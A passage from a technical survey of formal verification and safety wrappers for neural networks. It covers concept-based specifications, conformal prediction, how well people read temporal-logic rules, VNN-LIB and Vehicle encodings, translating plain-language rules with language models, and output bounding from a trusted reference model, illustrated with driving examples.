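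The boxes again contained too much. The largest enclosed the vectors of all images that the network put in a class. Boxes around only the correctly classified images had smaller violations, and splitting the images into groups with similar internal activity reduced the violations further. A few of these boxes had no violations, but only because each had shrunk to a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. They attribute many of the violations to noise, meaning vectors inside the box that don't correspond to realistic images.

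Another limitation is that the method reads the classifier's vector, not the image, so it can repeat the classifier's mistakes. In one case, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the image itself, but answered "ship" when Mangal and colleagues gave it the classifier's vector, converted with M and d. This is acceptable for their main purpose, which was to find out whether a network calls something a truck for sensible reasons. But a safety rule that relies on such a reading can fail to apply exactly when the network has misclassified the image.

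*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), a later paper, analyses the same comparisons statistically, without trying to prove them, to locate faults and to monitor a network while it runs.

### Regions defined by active neurons

A network's own neurons can also define a region. A ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of inputs by listing the required state of each neuron: 1 for on, 0 for off and * for either. The protected region contains every input that produces a matching pattern.

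Suppose a network takes r and w from the earlier example as inputs and has two hidden neurons, ReLU(r − w) and ReLU(r + w − 1). The pattern ⟨1, 1⟩ selects the inputs with r > w and r + w > 1, which make up a quarter of the input square. The pattern ⟨*, 1⟩ drops the condition on the first neuron and selects half the square. Geng and colleagues look for the loosest pattern that a verifier can prove. They start with the neuron states shared by inputs of one class, drop the condition on one neuron at a time, and keep each change if the verifier confirms that every matching input still gets the same class.

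Geng and colleagues illustrate the gain with one type of head-on encounter from ACAS Xu, in which the correct region for the advice "weak left" has an irregular shape. Verified cubes around three reference points covered 4.23 per cent of the region. Separate patterns for the three points covered 7.64 per cent, and a pattern common to all three covered 10.61 per cent. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36 per cent. Loosening that pattern raised coverage to 32.43 per cent, which still left about two-thirds of the region unprotected, even though ACAS Xu has only a handful of inputs. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate patterns, but verifying them was impractical.

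Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering all the data of a class could serve as a definition of the class that a machine can check. But the definition comes from the network it is supposed to test. If the network processes stop signs with stickers the same way as speed-limit signs, those stop signs can match the speed-limit pattern, and the proof will confirm the wrong answer. A person can't easily notice this by reading the pattern, which is a list of ones, zeros and stars. The pattern also has to be learned again after the network is retrained, since the neurons may no longer respond to the same features.

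### Rules on a layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one part estimates the named concepts and another makes the decision from those estimates. Rules can be attached to the concept layer or can replace the decision part entirely. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which rules replace the decision part.

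Suppose the rule is "brake if there is a stop sign or a red light", and the concept reader assigns a probability of 0.7 to the stop sign and 0.4 to the red light. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that the car has to brake is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. DeepProbLog, one of the systems that Bortolotti and colleagues use, makes calculations of this kind and gives zero probability to any decision that contradicts the rules for a given combination of concepts. This guarantee holds by construction, but it only covers the step from concepts to decision. A learned decision part is also easy to check if its inputs are yes-or-no values, since with ten concepts a program can try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

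If the decision part receives probabilities instead, they can carry information beyond the named concepts. The reader might output 0.91 for a stop sign on the left of the road and 0.97 for one on the right, and the decision part might learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage, which is the subject of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding each reading to yes or no removes such differences but also discards the reader's uncertainty.

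*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept to a particular part of the image, so a user can check where the model found it. On medical images, the model predicted about as well as standard concept bottleneck models. "Verifiable" here means that a person can inspect the evidence, and does not imply a formal proof.

### What a missed sign does to the guarantee

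As with the obstacle detector, these rules do not constrain the network on images where the concept detector misses the concept. If it misses 2 per cent of stop signs, 200 of every 10,000 images with a stop sign are unprotected.

The proof still limits how often the car can fail to brake at a stop sign. The car must brake whenever the detector finds a sign, so it can fail only at the 2 per cent of signs that the detector misses. The true failure rate may be much lower. Suppose the driving network alone would fail to brake at 3 per cent of signs. If its mistakes were independent of the detector's, both would fail at 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06 per cent of signs. But if both networks have trouble with the same faded or half-hidden signs, the rate could be as high as 2 per cent. This is why Xie and colleagues' advice to train the networks on different data matters, although a half-hidden sign may still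 be difficult for both.

False alarms also matter when a wrapper enforces the rule. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a stop sign, and the detector finds 98 of them but also reports a sign in 1 per cent of the other images. That produces 99 false alarms, so about half of the forced braking will be unnecessary. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed signs but usually increases false alarms.

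### Right answers from wrong concepts

The miss rate can at least be measured if someone has labelled the concepts. Many models with a rule layer learn only from the correct final answers, which may not reveal that the concepts are wrong. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, give the example of a model that adds two handwritten digits. Shown a 3 and a 5, it might read two 4s and still output 8. Bembenek and Murray call a model output correct on an input if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if it has read the right concepts. If the rules are right, symbol correctness implies output correctness, but not the reverse.

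In some tasks, it is impossible to tell from a model's final answers whether its concepts are right. Suppose a model reads two handwritten bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, it still gets every output right with the wrong concepts. Bembenek and Murray show that more data, a better architecture or higher accuracy cannot help, because both readings fit every possible training example equally well.

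Addition is less ambiguous. Suppose the model always reads the digit d as the value v(d). To add two copies of d correctly, it needs 2v(d) = 2d, so v(d) = d. A model that gets every possible sum right therefore can't consistently misread a digit. But if the training data contained only the pairs 3 and 5, and 2 and 6, the model could read every digit as 4 and still get every training sum right. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on a set of digit sums designed to encourage them. Its answer was correct 72 per cent of the time, but it read both digits correctly only 13 per cent of the time.

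A shortcut can remain harmless until the rules change. Suppose a car learns to brake if there is a stop sign or a pedestrian, and its training labels show only whether it should brake. The model might swap the two concepts and still brake correctly every time. If the owner then adds a rule that after a full stop the car may drive past a stop sign but must wait for a pedestrian, the car will stop for a pedestrian, classify the pedestrian as a stop sign, and drive on.

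The same problem limits what we can conclude from a proof about the rules. In Bembenek and Murray's addition example, it is easy to prove that the output is at least as large as each digit the model predicted. Whether this also holds for the digits in the images depends on symbol correctness. Their impossibility result assumes that training gives no information about the true concepts, so labelling the concepts in some of the images is an obvious remedy. But labelling takes extra work from people who know the subject, which training on final answers was meant to avoid.

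### Attacks on the concept reading

An attacker can cause a wrong reading. Geng and colleagues note that changes too small for a person to notice can significantly alter a neural network's predictions, and a concept detector is itself a neural network. In the example with r and w, a sign with r = 0.7 and w = 0.65 has a sum of 1.35, so the detector outputs "yes". Reducing both numbers by 0.03 lowers the sum to 1.29, and the output becomes "no". A wrapper that limits the speed only after a "yes" then leaves the driving network unrestricted. An attacker could also make the detector report a sign that isn't there, forcing the car to brake.

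Developers can combine two proofs to defend against small changes to an image. The first shows that the detector outputs "yes" for every image within a distance ε of a given photograph of a stop sign. The second shows that the driving network brakes whenever the detector outputs "yes". Together they prove that the car brakes for every image within ε of that photograph. The result covers only photographs that someone has checked and changes no larger than ε, so it may well not cover a sticker on a sign.

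*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes searching for violations of concept-based properties to make networks more robust. Mangal and colleagues suggest that Con_spec rules could detect attacks at run time. But the concept readings these rules use come from the network's own internal vector, so a change that causes an error in the network's output might also cause an error in the check.

### Sets of readings with a stated error rate

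A wrapper can use a set of plausible readings instead of a single one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that builds such sets to contain the true value with a chosen probability. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, describe the version most practical for neural networks, which needs labelled examples that were not used in training.

Suppose a developer has 99 such images and wants the set to contain the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. For each image, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the reader gave to the true value. The 90th smallest of these scores becomes the threshold. If it is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every value with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.95 for "sign" and 0.05 for "no sign" give a set containing only "sign", while 0.8 and 0.2 give a set containing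 both. A cautious wrapper can apply the braking rule whenever "sign" is in the set.

The stated rate is an average over all images, which can be misleading for rare concepts. If only 1 per cent of images contain a stop sign, a reader that always returns the set {no sign} is right 99 per cent of the time, so it meets a 98 per cent target even though it misses every sign. To obtain a rate for stop signs alone, the developer has to set the threshold using only images that contain one. A 98 per cent target requires at least 49 such images, because with fewer the method has to include "sign" in every set.

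Ledaguenel and colleagues make the sets smaller by removing every combination of labels that breaks a known rule. This preserves the stated rate only if the true labels always satisfy the rule. For example, a rule that a traffic light shows exactly one colour would make the method remove the correct answer in countries where red and amber light up together.

Bortolotti and colleagues apply the same idea to concepts and decisions at once. Their method, COCOCO, constructs a set of concept combinations and a set of decisions. It then removes each concept combination that leads to none of the listed decisions, and each decision that follows from none of the listed combinations. One pass makes the sets consistent. The table shows their results with DeepProbLog, with a 90 per cent target for both sets. "Size" is the average number of concept combinations in a set, and "coverage" is how often the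 set contained the true combination.

| Task | Best single reading correct (%) | Size before removal | Coverage before (%) | Size after removal | Coverage after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47 | 5.30 | 91 | 2.90 | 83 |
| RIVAL10 images | 43 | 6.33 | 92 | 5.85 | 84 |
| Restaurant reviews | 18 | 75.06 | 90 | 53.49 | 83 |
| Digit sums with shortcuts | 13 | 100.00 | 100 | 12.13 | 90 |

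Coverage fell because the removal can discard a true concept combination when the correct decision is missing from the other set. The guarantee allows for this by adding the two error rates, so two 90 per cent targets give at least 80 per cent after the removal if the rules are correct and complete. For RIVAL10 the rules are incomplete, since cars and trucks have the same list of attributes, as do dogs and horses. The guaranteed rate for the final label therefore drops to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62 per cent, although the measured rate was 89 per cent.

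In the digit-sum example of a reasoning shortcut, the set contained all 100 possible pairs of digits before the removal, which correctly indicated that the readings were worthless. A user who saw only the model's best guess would have received a single pair, usually a wrong one. But the method needs true concept labels to set its thresholds, so it cannot reveal a shortcut without them.

The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. If the threshold was set on summer photographs, the guaranteed error rate does not apply to signs covered in snow or to images that an attacker has altered.

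## Checking that a rule says what its author meant

A wrapper enforces a rule exactly as written, including any mistakes, and a verifier proves or refutes that same rule. A formula has a defined meaning, unlike a network's weights, so reviewers might be able to find such mistakes by reading it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that people can do this with rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such rules interpretable or made similar claims, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

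### How well people read formal rules

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which can express statements such as "between seconds 5 and 10, the agent stays left of the line".

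Each participant saw a small grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag, together with a rule that restricts blue's movements. Blue wins by keeping away from the red agents, fetching a flag and bringing it home. Participants had to decide whether the rule is valid, meaning that every plan that obeys it wins, whether no plan can obey it, or whether some plan obeys it and still loses. After practice questions with feedback, they judged 30 cases each, rated their confidence on a five-point scale and received extra money for every correct answer.

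Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33 per cent on average. Answering "valid" every time would average 50 per cent, because half of the rules in the pool were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop once they find one winning plan and don't look for a losing one. This is the worse kind of error for a safety rule, because the reviewer approves a rule that permits harm.

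Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The others were slightly more confident in their right answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. Siu and colleagues also showed the rules as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy.

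Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a sequence of steps using the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Two of them had attended a research talk on robot planning in which the introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first of four rounds, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's, and Greenman and colleagues used the most revealing ones to design the later surveys. Those surveys included 57 students, 29 researchers with LTL experience, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

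| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47 | 28 | 47 |

Participants did better when they only had to decide whether a given sequence of lights satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found a misconception in 64 of the 513 answers that 57 students gave to such questions, about one in eight.

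The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". The formula "if Red, then next Green" applies only to the first step, and a rule for the whole sequence needs "always" in front. For the sentence "the red light is on in exactly one state", four of the researchers' answers and those of 15 students wrongly amounted to "eventually, Red is on and from the next step it is always off". This formula also allows a light to flash five times before going off for good.

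The catalogue of errors wrongly lists "(always Red) until (not Red)" as a formula that no sequence can satisfy. If the red light is off at the first step, the condition after "until" is already met, and there is no earlier step at which "always Red" must hold. Every sequence that starts with the red light off therefore satisfies the formula.

### How far this applies to range rules

Neither study tested rules like "if d ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 2". Such a rule concerns a single moment, so it cannot cause confusion about "until" or a missing "always". The 45 per cent figure also measures more than reading, since participants had to work out what could happen in the game.

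A range rule can raise the same kind of question. Suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It then needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, which is 25 metres at v = 20. Starting to brake at ten metres is enough only up to about 12.6 metres per second, and someone can fully understand the driving rule without noticing this limit.

Some of these errors have little to do with time. Readers may approve any "for all" statement after seeing one favourable example, and they also misread implications. In a test by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, cited by Siu and colleagues, students on a specification course read rules in Z, a language that is not built around time. They interpreted 89 per cent of the symbols correctly but only 79 per cent of the implications. A single range rule is probably much easier to read than the rules in the capture-the-flag test, but these results give little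 reason to rely on reading alone, especially when several rules apply at once.

### Writing the rule for a verifier

The author also has to put the rule into a form that a tool accepts. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for verifiers, a file declares a variable for each number that enters or leaves the network and then lists inequalities between them. The verifier searches for values that satisfy all the inequalities, so the file has to describe a violation of the rule. For the driving rule, this is

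d ≤ 10, and (y < 0 or y > 2).

If the verifier finds no input that breaks the rule, the rule holds. An author who reverses the rule by hand can make two simple mistakes. The first is to leave the limits as "0 ≤ y ≤ 2", which makes the verifier search for inputs with a permitted output. A network then passes only if it breaks the rule everywhere in the region. The second is to write "y < 0 and y > 2" instead of "y < 0 or y > 2". No number satisfies both conditions, so every network passes.

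A rule in the first version of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, so the language couldn't express the stop-sign rule, in which a second network judges the image. Rules also couldn't refer to hidden neurons or to a data set stored elsewhere. The second version allows rules about more than one network, but a rule's meaning also depends on the files that contain the networks. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the usual format for these files, ONNX, has no formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without mathematics.

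Units are another source of mistakes, because developers usually rescale a network's inputs. If distances from 0 to 100 metres become numbers from 0 to 1, the limit of ten metres becomes 0.1. If the rule's author writes 10 by mistake, the rule applies to every input, since no rescaled distance is greater than 1.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, called such hand-written inequalities error-prone and almost unintelligible to experts in the application. They developed Vehicle, a language in which the author writes the rule in ordinary units and a compiler produces the verifier's input. A more recent paper, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, shows the conversion for a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A network reads the car's current position x and previous position p, both in metres from the centre of the road, and outputs a change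 c in its sideways velocity. The rule is:

if −3.25 ≤ x ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25, then −1.25 < c + 2x − p < 1.25.

The 3.25 is half the width of the road plus 0.25 metres for sensor error. The network receives the rescaled values x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (p + 4)/8, so the limits on both inputs become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting x = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4 gives

c + 2x − p = c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

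The network breaks the rule if this is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. Vehicle therefore generates one search for c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 and another for c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25. Someone who knows about roads could check the 3.25 in the original rule but not the 2.75 in the first search.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into the original units. Vehicle also reports which part of a rule the verifier cannot handle, such as a product of two variables. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the verifier's input and the training objective that Vehicle generates both correspond to the rule. But the rule's author still supplies the rescaling formula, and an error in it changes the protected region. Daggitt and colleagues expect experts in the application to be able to read and check these rules. This is plausible, but participants in the capture-the-flag test were no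 more accurate when English replaced the symbols.

NeVer2 is designed for practitioners without a background in formal methods or machine learning. It combines training and verification in one program and displays the network as a diagram. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues used it in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed unless the car ahead is too close. Their networks read the car's own speed (0 to 50 metres per second), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance to it (0 to 150 metres), and output an acceleration. A rule consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output, and each condition describes one or more bounded regions.

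Even with a more convenient program, an author can misunderstand what the inputs mean. In the cruise-control example, the relative speed is negative when the car ahead is slower. An author who assumes that positive values mean "getting closer" would protect the situations in which the car ahead is pulling away. A distance of 150 metres can also mean that there is no car ahead. In a quarter of the box formed by the three ranges, the two speeds add up to less than zero, so the car ahead is reversing. A rule for the whole box covers these cases whether or not its author thought of them. The author can exclude reversing cars with one more inequality, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no exact mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in practice.

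### Translating rules from plain language

With a language model, the author of a rule can write an ordinary sentence and have software translate it into formal notation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) does this for LTL. The user provides a requirement and defines each symbol, for example that q means "obstacle detection active". A language model with three billion parameters rewrites the requirement in a restricted form of English, such as "always, if q, then eventually s". Each keyword corresponds to one operator, so a conventional program can convert this sentence into a formula unambiguously. Another program checks that at least one sequence satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. If the formula fails this check, a repair step tries small changes.

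On test requirements from 13 fields, including aviation and medical devices, 86.2 per cent of the outputs passed these checks, but only 27.8 per cent were logically equivalent to the reference formula. That is about a third of the outputs that passed. The share with the intended meaning may be somewhat higher, because an ambiguous sentence can have more than one reasonable translation. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed. In 41 per cent, an operator applied to the wrong part of the sentence, as when "(p until q) implies r" replaces "p until (q implies r)". In another 28 per cent, the system confused similar operators, such as "until" and its weaker variants.

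The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4 per cent when given five examples. It dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

*VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) translates requirements into propositional logic, which combines yes-or-no statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". After a language model writes the formula, *VeriTrans* translates it back into English. A program compares the words in this text with those in the original and accepts the formula if the similarity is at least 75 out of 100. A solver then determines whether the formula can be true at all.

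On 2,100 logic puzzles, the solver's answer was correct in 94.46 per cent of cases. This is a weak test of meaning because "p and q" and "p or q" can both be true, so confusing them would not change the solver's answer. The similarity threshold kept 67.7 per cent of the puzzles, and 94.2 per cent of those had the correct answer, which is no better than without the threshold. The similarity score was more informative about the formulas themselves. Liu, Srivastava and colleagues counted 98.3 per cent of formulas with scores of 90 or more as equivalent to the reference, compared with 54.1 per cent of those with scores below 70. A low score is therefore a useful warning, but they state that translating back and forth does not test whether the formula and the sentence mean the same.

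The sentence "The car may exceed 2 metres per second only if the obstacle is more than 10 metres away" can be correctly translated as "if y > 2, then d > 10", where y is the car's speed and d is its distance from the obstacle. This is equivalent to "if d ≤ 10, then y ≤ 2". Suppose the system produces "if d > 10, then y > 2" instead. This formula can be satisfied and is not always true, so it passes both logical checks. Translated back, it becomes "If the obstacle is more than 10 metres away, the car exceeds 2 metres per second", which has almost the same words as the original. But it requires the car to exceed 2 metres per second when the obstacle is more than 10 metres away, and sets no speed limit when the obstacle is closer. Companies that turn written policies into rules for AI agents face the same difficulty.

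One example is enough to expose this error. The author would expect d = 8 and y = 5 to violate the rule, but the translated rule allows these values.

### A checking procedure for the driving rules

Judging examples seems easier than writing or reading rules. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs beside a rule, and Greenman and colleagues suspect asking for one sequence that satisfies a formula and one that violates it would have prevented some errors. Neither group has tested its suggestion. The procedure below applies both to the rule "if d ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 2", where d ranges from 0 to 100 metres, and v and y from 0 to 30 metres per second.

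**Restating the rule in words.** A program should generate the text from the file that the wrapper will load, using fixed phrases. A language model might instead write what the author probably meant, which would hide any mistake in the rule. For example, the program could print "If the distance reading is 10 metres or less, then at every speed the target speed must be between 0 and 2 metres per second. At greater distances, this rule sets no limit." The second sentence of this example is important because people easily forget that a rule does nothing outside its region.

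An author can check a rule by judging examples near its boundary. A program picks inputs just inside and just outside each limit, and the author decides whether each output should be allowed before seeing what the rule allows. About half of the examples should be violations, since people tend to overlook those. A few extreme cases are also worth including.

| d | v | y | Under the rule | What the author might notice |
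|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 5 | 2.0 | allowed | Both limits include their end points |
| 10.0 | 5 | 2.1 | forbidden | |
| 9.9 | 20 | 3.0 | forbidden | The current speed makes no difference |
| 10.1 | 5 | 30 | allowed | The limit disappears within 10 centimetres |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | allowed | A stationary car may drive at a wall one metre away |
| 8 | 25 | 0 | allowed | The car obeys the rule but cannot stop in time |

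The fifth example suggests a limit that falls with distance, such as y ≤ d/5, and the last suggests a region that depends on speed. If the author is unsure which of two versions is right, the program can look for inputs on which they differ. For example, under d ≤ 10, the point d = 8, v = 4 is protected and d = 12, v = 28 is not, while d ≤ 0.5v reverses both results. This follows Siu and colleagues' proposal to ask people which of several rules is right instead of whether a particular rule is.

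**Trivial and impossible rules.** A rule is trivial if no input can meet its condition, such as v ≥ 35 when speeds end at 30, or if it allows every output the system can produce, such as y ≤ 30. A rule is impossible to obey if some input meets its condition but has no allowed output. A standard satisfiability check can miss impossible rules. For example, "if d ≤ 10, then y < 0 and y > 2" passes because it is true whenever d is greater than 10. The program therefore has to check separately that at least one input meets the condition and that every such input has at least one allowed output. Counting the recorded inputs that meet the condition can also help, because a count of zero may be due to a mistake in the units.

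**One check is whether the rules contradict each other.** Suppose someone adds a second rule so that the car does not brake sharply in fast traffic: if v ≥ 20, then y ≥ 15. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but both apply at d = 8 and v = 25. The first requires y ≤ 2 and the second requires y ≥ 15, so no output is allowed. The same happens at every point with d ≤ 10 and v ≥ 20.

Testing on the recordings would not reveal the conflict, because in the recorded driving v is never above 10 when d ≤ 10. A general check for satisfiability would not find it either, since d = 50, v = 5, y = 3 satisfies both rules. Retraining the network cannot solve the problem, and a wrapper would hide it. If the wrapper lowers the output to 2 and then raises it to 15, the car drives towards the obstacle at 15 metres per second. In the opposite order, the same corrections give a target speed of 2.

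To find such conflicts, the program checks whether the regions of each pair of rules overlap and, if so, whether their allowed outputs do. A set of 30 rules, such as those mined from older algorithms, has 435 pairs. If there is a single output and every rule allows one interval, checking pairs is enough, because intervals that all overlap in pairs have a point in common. If the outputs are categories, the program also has to check larger groups of rules. For example, three rules that apply at once might allow "left or straight", "straight or right" and "left or right". Any two of them share an option, but no option is allowed by all three.

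**Repairing the rules and repeating the checks.** The author has to decide which rule takes priority. Restricting the second rule to d > 10 removes the contradiction but leaves the car too little room to stop. At v = 25 metres per second, the car would have to keep a target speed of at least 15 metres per second until it was 10 metres from the obstacle, although it needs about 39 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared. Restricting the rule to d ≥ 60 allows for the braking distance at 30 metres per second, which is about 56 metres, but not for the delay before the brakes act. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 6 metres and brings the total to about 62, so 60 is still slightly too low.

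## Bounding the output region by region from a trusted model

In the rules so far, somebody had to choose the output limits. For many physical systems, engineers already trust a reference model M, such as the equations of motion of a car, and a program can calculate the limits from it. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Dynamics Models to Natural Constraints* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) describes a symbolic wrapper of this kind, first presented in 2022. The wrapper divides the input space into cells, estimates the range of M's outputs in each cell, and keeps the network's output within that range.

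The networks in their experiments are dynamics models, which predict a system's next state from its current state and a control action. Planning software uses these predictions to choose actions. M could make the predictions alone, but simple equations leave out effects such as tyre slip and air resistance, which a network can learn from recordings.

However, the network may learn things that contradict basic physics. A car at rest with no throttle should stay at rest, but Sridhar and colleagues report that a network trained on recordings of a real vehicle broke this rule. They credit *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues, 2019) with showing how hard the rule is to learn. Even small errors matter, because a planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input. If the network moves a parked car by one centimetre per step, its predicted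 position is off by 20 centimetres after 20 steps.

The wrapper is meant to keep each predicted quantity within a distance δ of M's value for every input. The protected region is therefore the whole input space, and the allowed output set changes with the input.

### From sample inputs to cells

The method starts with two sets of inputs. The first comes from recordings and includes the correct next states. The second contains unlabeled inputs that the developer samples from the whole input space, with emphasis on important situations such as a car at rest. These inputs need no labels because a program can run M on them.

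An algorithm called a growing neural gas condenses both collections into a smaller number of typical points, called memories. It goes through the inputs one at a time, moving the nearest memory a little towards each input and that memory's neighbours less. Suppose there are memories at d = 4 and d = 17 and the next input is d = 6. If the step is a tenth of the distance, the memory at 4 moves to 4.2. From time to time, the algorithm adds a memory where the existing ones fit worst. It also links memories that are close to the same inputs, making them neighbours. The memories end up densest where the inputs are densest, so situations the developer emphasised get more memories.

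Each memory then gets a cell containing all inputs closer to it than to any other memory. The boundary between two neighbouring cells lies halfway between their memories. With several input variables, each boundary gives a linear inequality, so the cells are polytopes like those people write by hand. Like the cubes for the glider, the cells depend on how the developer scales the variables.

### Calculating the limits and applying them

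For each cell, the program samples points, runs M on them and records the lowest and highest value of each output. These values are the cell's limits, Lo and Up. If f(s) is the network's raw output for an input s, the wrapped output is

y = Lo + σ(f(s)) · (Up − Lo),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The wrapped output therefore stays between Lo and Up whatever the weights are.

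Suppose a trusted formula gives the car's target speed as M(d) = 0.2d, and there are memories at d = 5 and d = 15. The cell around the first memory runs from 0 to 10, so the target speed there must stay between 0 and 2. If the network's raw output is 0.85, the sigmoid gives about 0.7 and the target speed is 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Just past d = 10, the limits change to 2 and 4, and the same raw output gives 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4. The target speed therefore jumps by 2 metres per second within a few centimetres. Other methods avoid such jumps by blending the limits of neighbouring regions.

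In the cell from 0 to 10, the output can differ from M by up to 2. At d = 1, for example, M gives 0.2 but the wrapper allows 1.8. With twice as many memories, each cell is 5 metres long, and the limits become 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and so on. The largest possible difference and the jump both fall to 1.

This wrapper would not enforce a strict rule such as y ≤ d/5, because it allows outputs on both sides of M. To enforce that rule, a developer would have to set each cell's upper limit to M's lowest value in that cell, which is 0 for the cell from 0 to 10. The sigmoid also never reaches 0 or 1, so the wrapped network can approach a target speed of zero in this cell but never output it.

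### Training through the limits

Training includes the formula, so the weights adjust to the limits from the start. The sigmoid is almost flat near its ends, so when an output is close to a limit, changing the weights has little effect on it and learning slows down. Sridhar and colleagues therefore let training start with wider limits and multiply the extra width by a factor γ at each step, which tightens the limits towards the calculated ones. With γ = 0.99, their setting for the artificial pancreas, about 1 per cent of the extra width remains after 460 steps. For the car they used γ = 0, which applies the calculated limits almost immediately. The guarantee holds only once the program uses the calculated limits, so a network still in training can break them.

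The training loss, called the augmented Lagrangian, adds two penalties to the prediction error, one proportional to the size of a violation and one proportional to its square. Suppose the output is 3, M gives 1 and δ is 0.5, so the violation is 1.5. With weights of 1 and 2, the penalties add 1.5 + 2 × 1.5² = 6 to the loss. The training program adjusts the weights as it goes, usually raising them while violations persist. The baseline is an ordinary network trained with the same loss but without the wrapper. This loss is a more careful version of the soft penalty and acts on the extra inputs as well as the recorded ones, but it alone does not guarantee that the output stays within the bounds.

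### How far the output can be from the reference model

The guarantee depends on a lemma. Suppose M's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Let |S| be the greatest distance between two points in a cell S, and let Lo and Up be values that M takes somewhere in that cell. Then every number between Lo and Up differs from M's output anywhere in the cell by at most L · |S|.

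To prove this, take any number z between Lo and Up. M is continuous and the cell is connected, so M must equal z at some point in the cell. Every point in the cell is within |S| of that one, so M differs from z by at most L · |S| throughout the cell. In the driving example, L = 0.2 and |S| = 10, which gives the distance of 2 found above. For the whole input space, the guaranteed distance δ is L times the size of the largest cell.

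The guaranteed distance still holds when the limits come from samples, because missing M's lowest and highest values only narrows the range. If the program samples d = 1, 4 and 9, the limits become 0.2 and 1.8, and every output between them is still a value that M takes in the cell. The narrower range does reduce accuracy, because at d = 10 the output can no longer reach M's value of 2, even if that value matches the recordings.

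The assumption about M's slope matters more. Suppose M gives 0 for d < 5 and 2 for d ≥ 5. A cell that spans d = 5 has limits of 0 and 2 however small it is, so the network may output 2 just below d = 5, where M gives 0. Models of collisions or of wheels that start to slip can contain jumps like this. Sridhar and colleagues also allow M to be a black box, a program that developers can run but whose formula they don't have. The lemma still applies if the program is Lipschitz, but nobody can calculate L from samples alone, because the steepest part may lie between them. The developer then knows that some δ holds but not how large it is. If the formula is available, methods such as interval arithmetic can calculate tight limits for each cell directly.

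Adding memories shrinks the cells less when there are many input variables. With one variable, doubling the number of memories halves the width of each cell. The artificial pancreas has 31, and halving the width of every cell in every direction would take about two billion times as many memories. The neural gas avoids much of this increase by placing memories only where there are inputs, which usually fill a small part of the space. But cells in the empty parts stay large, and the output limits there may be too wide to be of much use.

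### What the limits do to accuracy

Sridhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about accuracy. It concerns a simpler wrapper that clips outputs to the cell's range, like the clamp in the first driving example. Suppose the network's error is less than ε for every input. According to the theorem, the error after clipping is then less than

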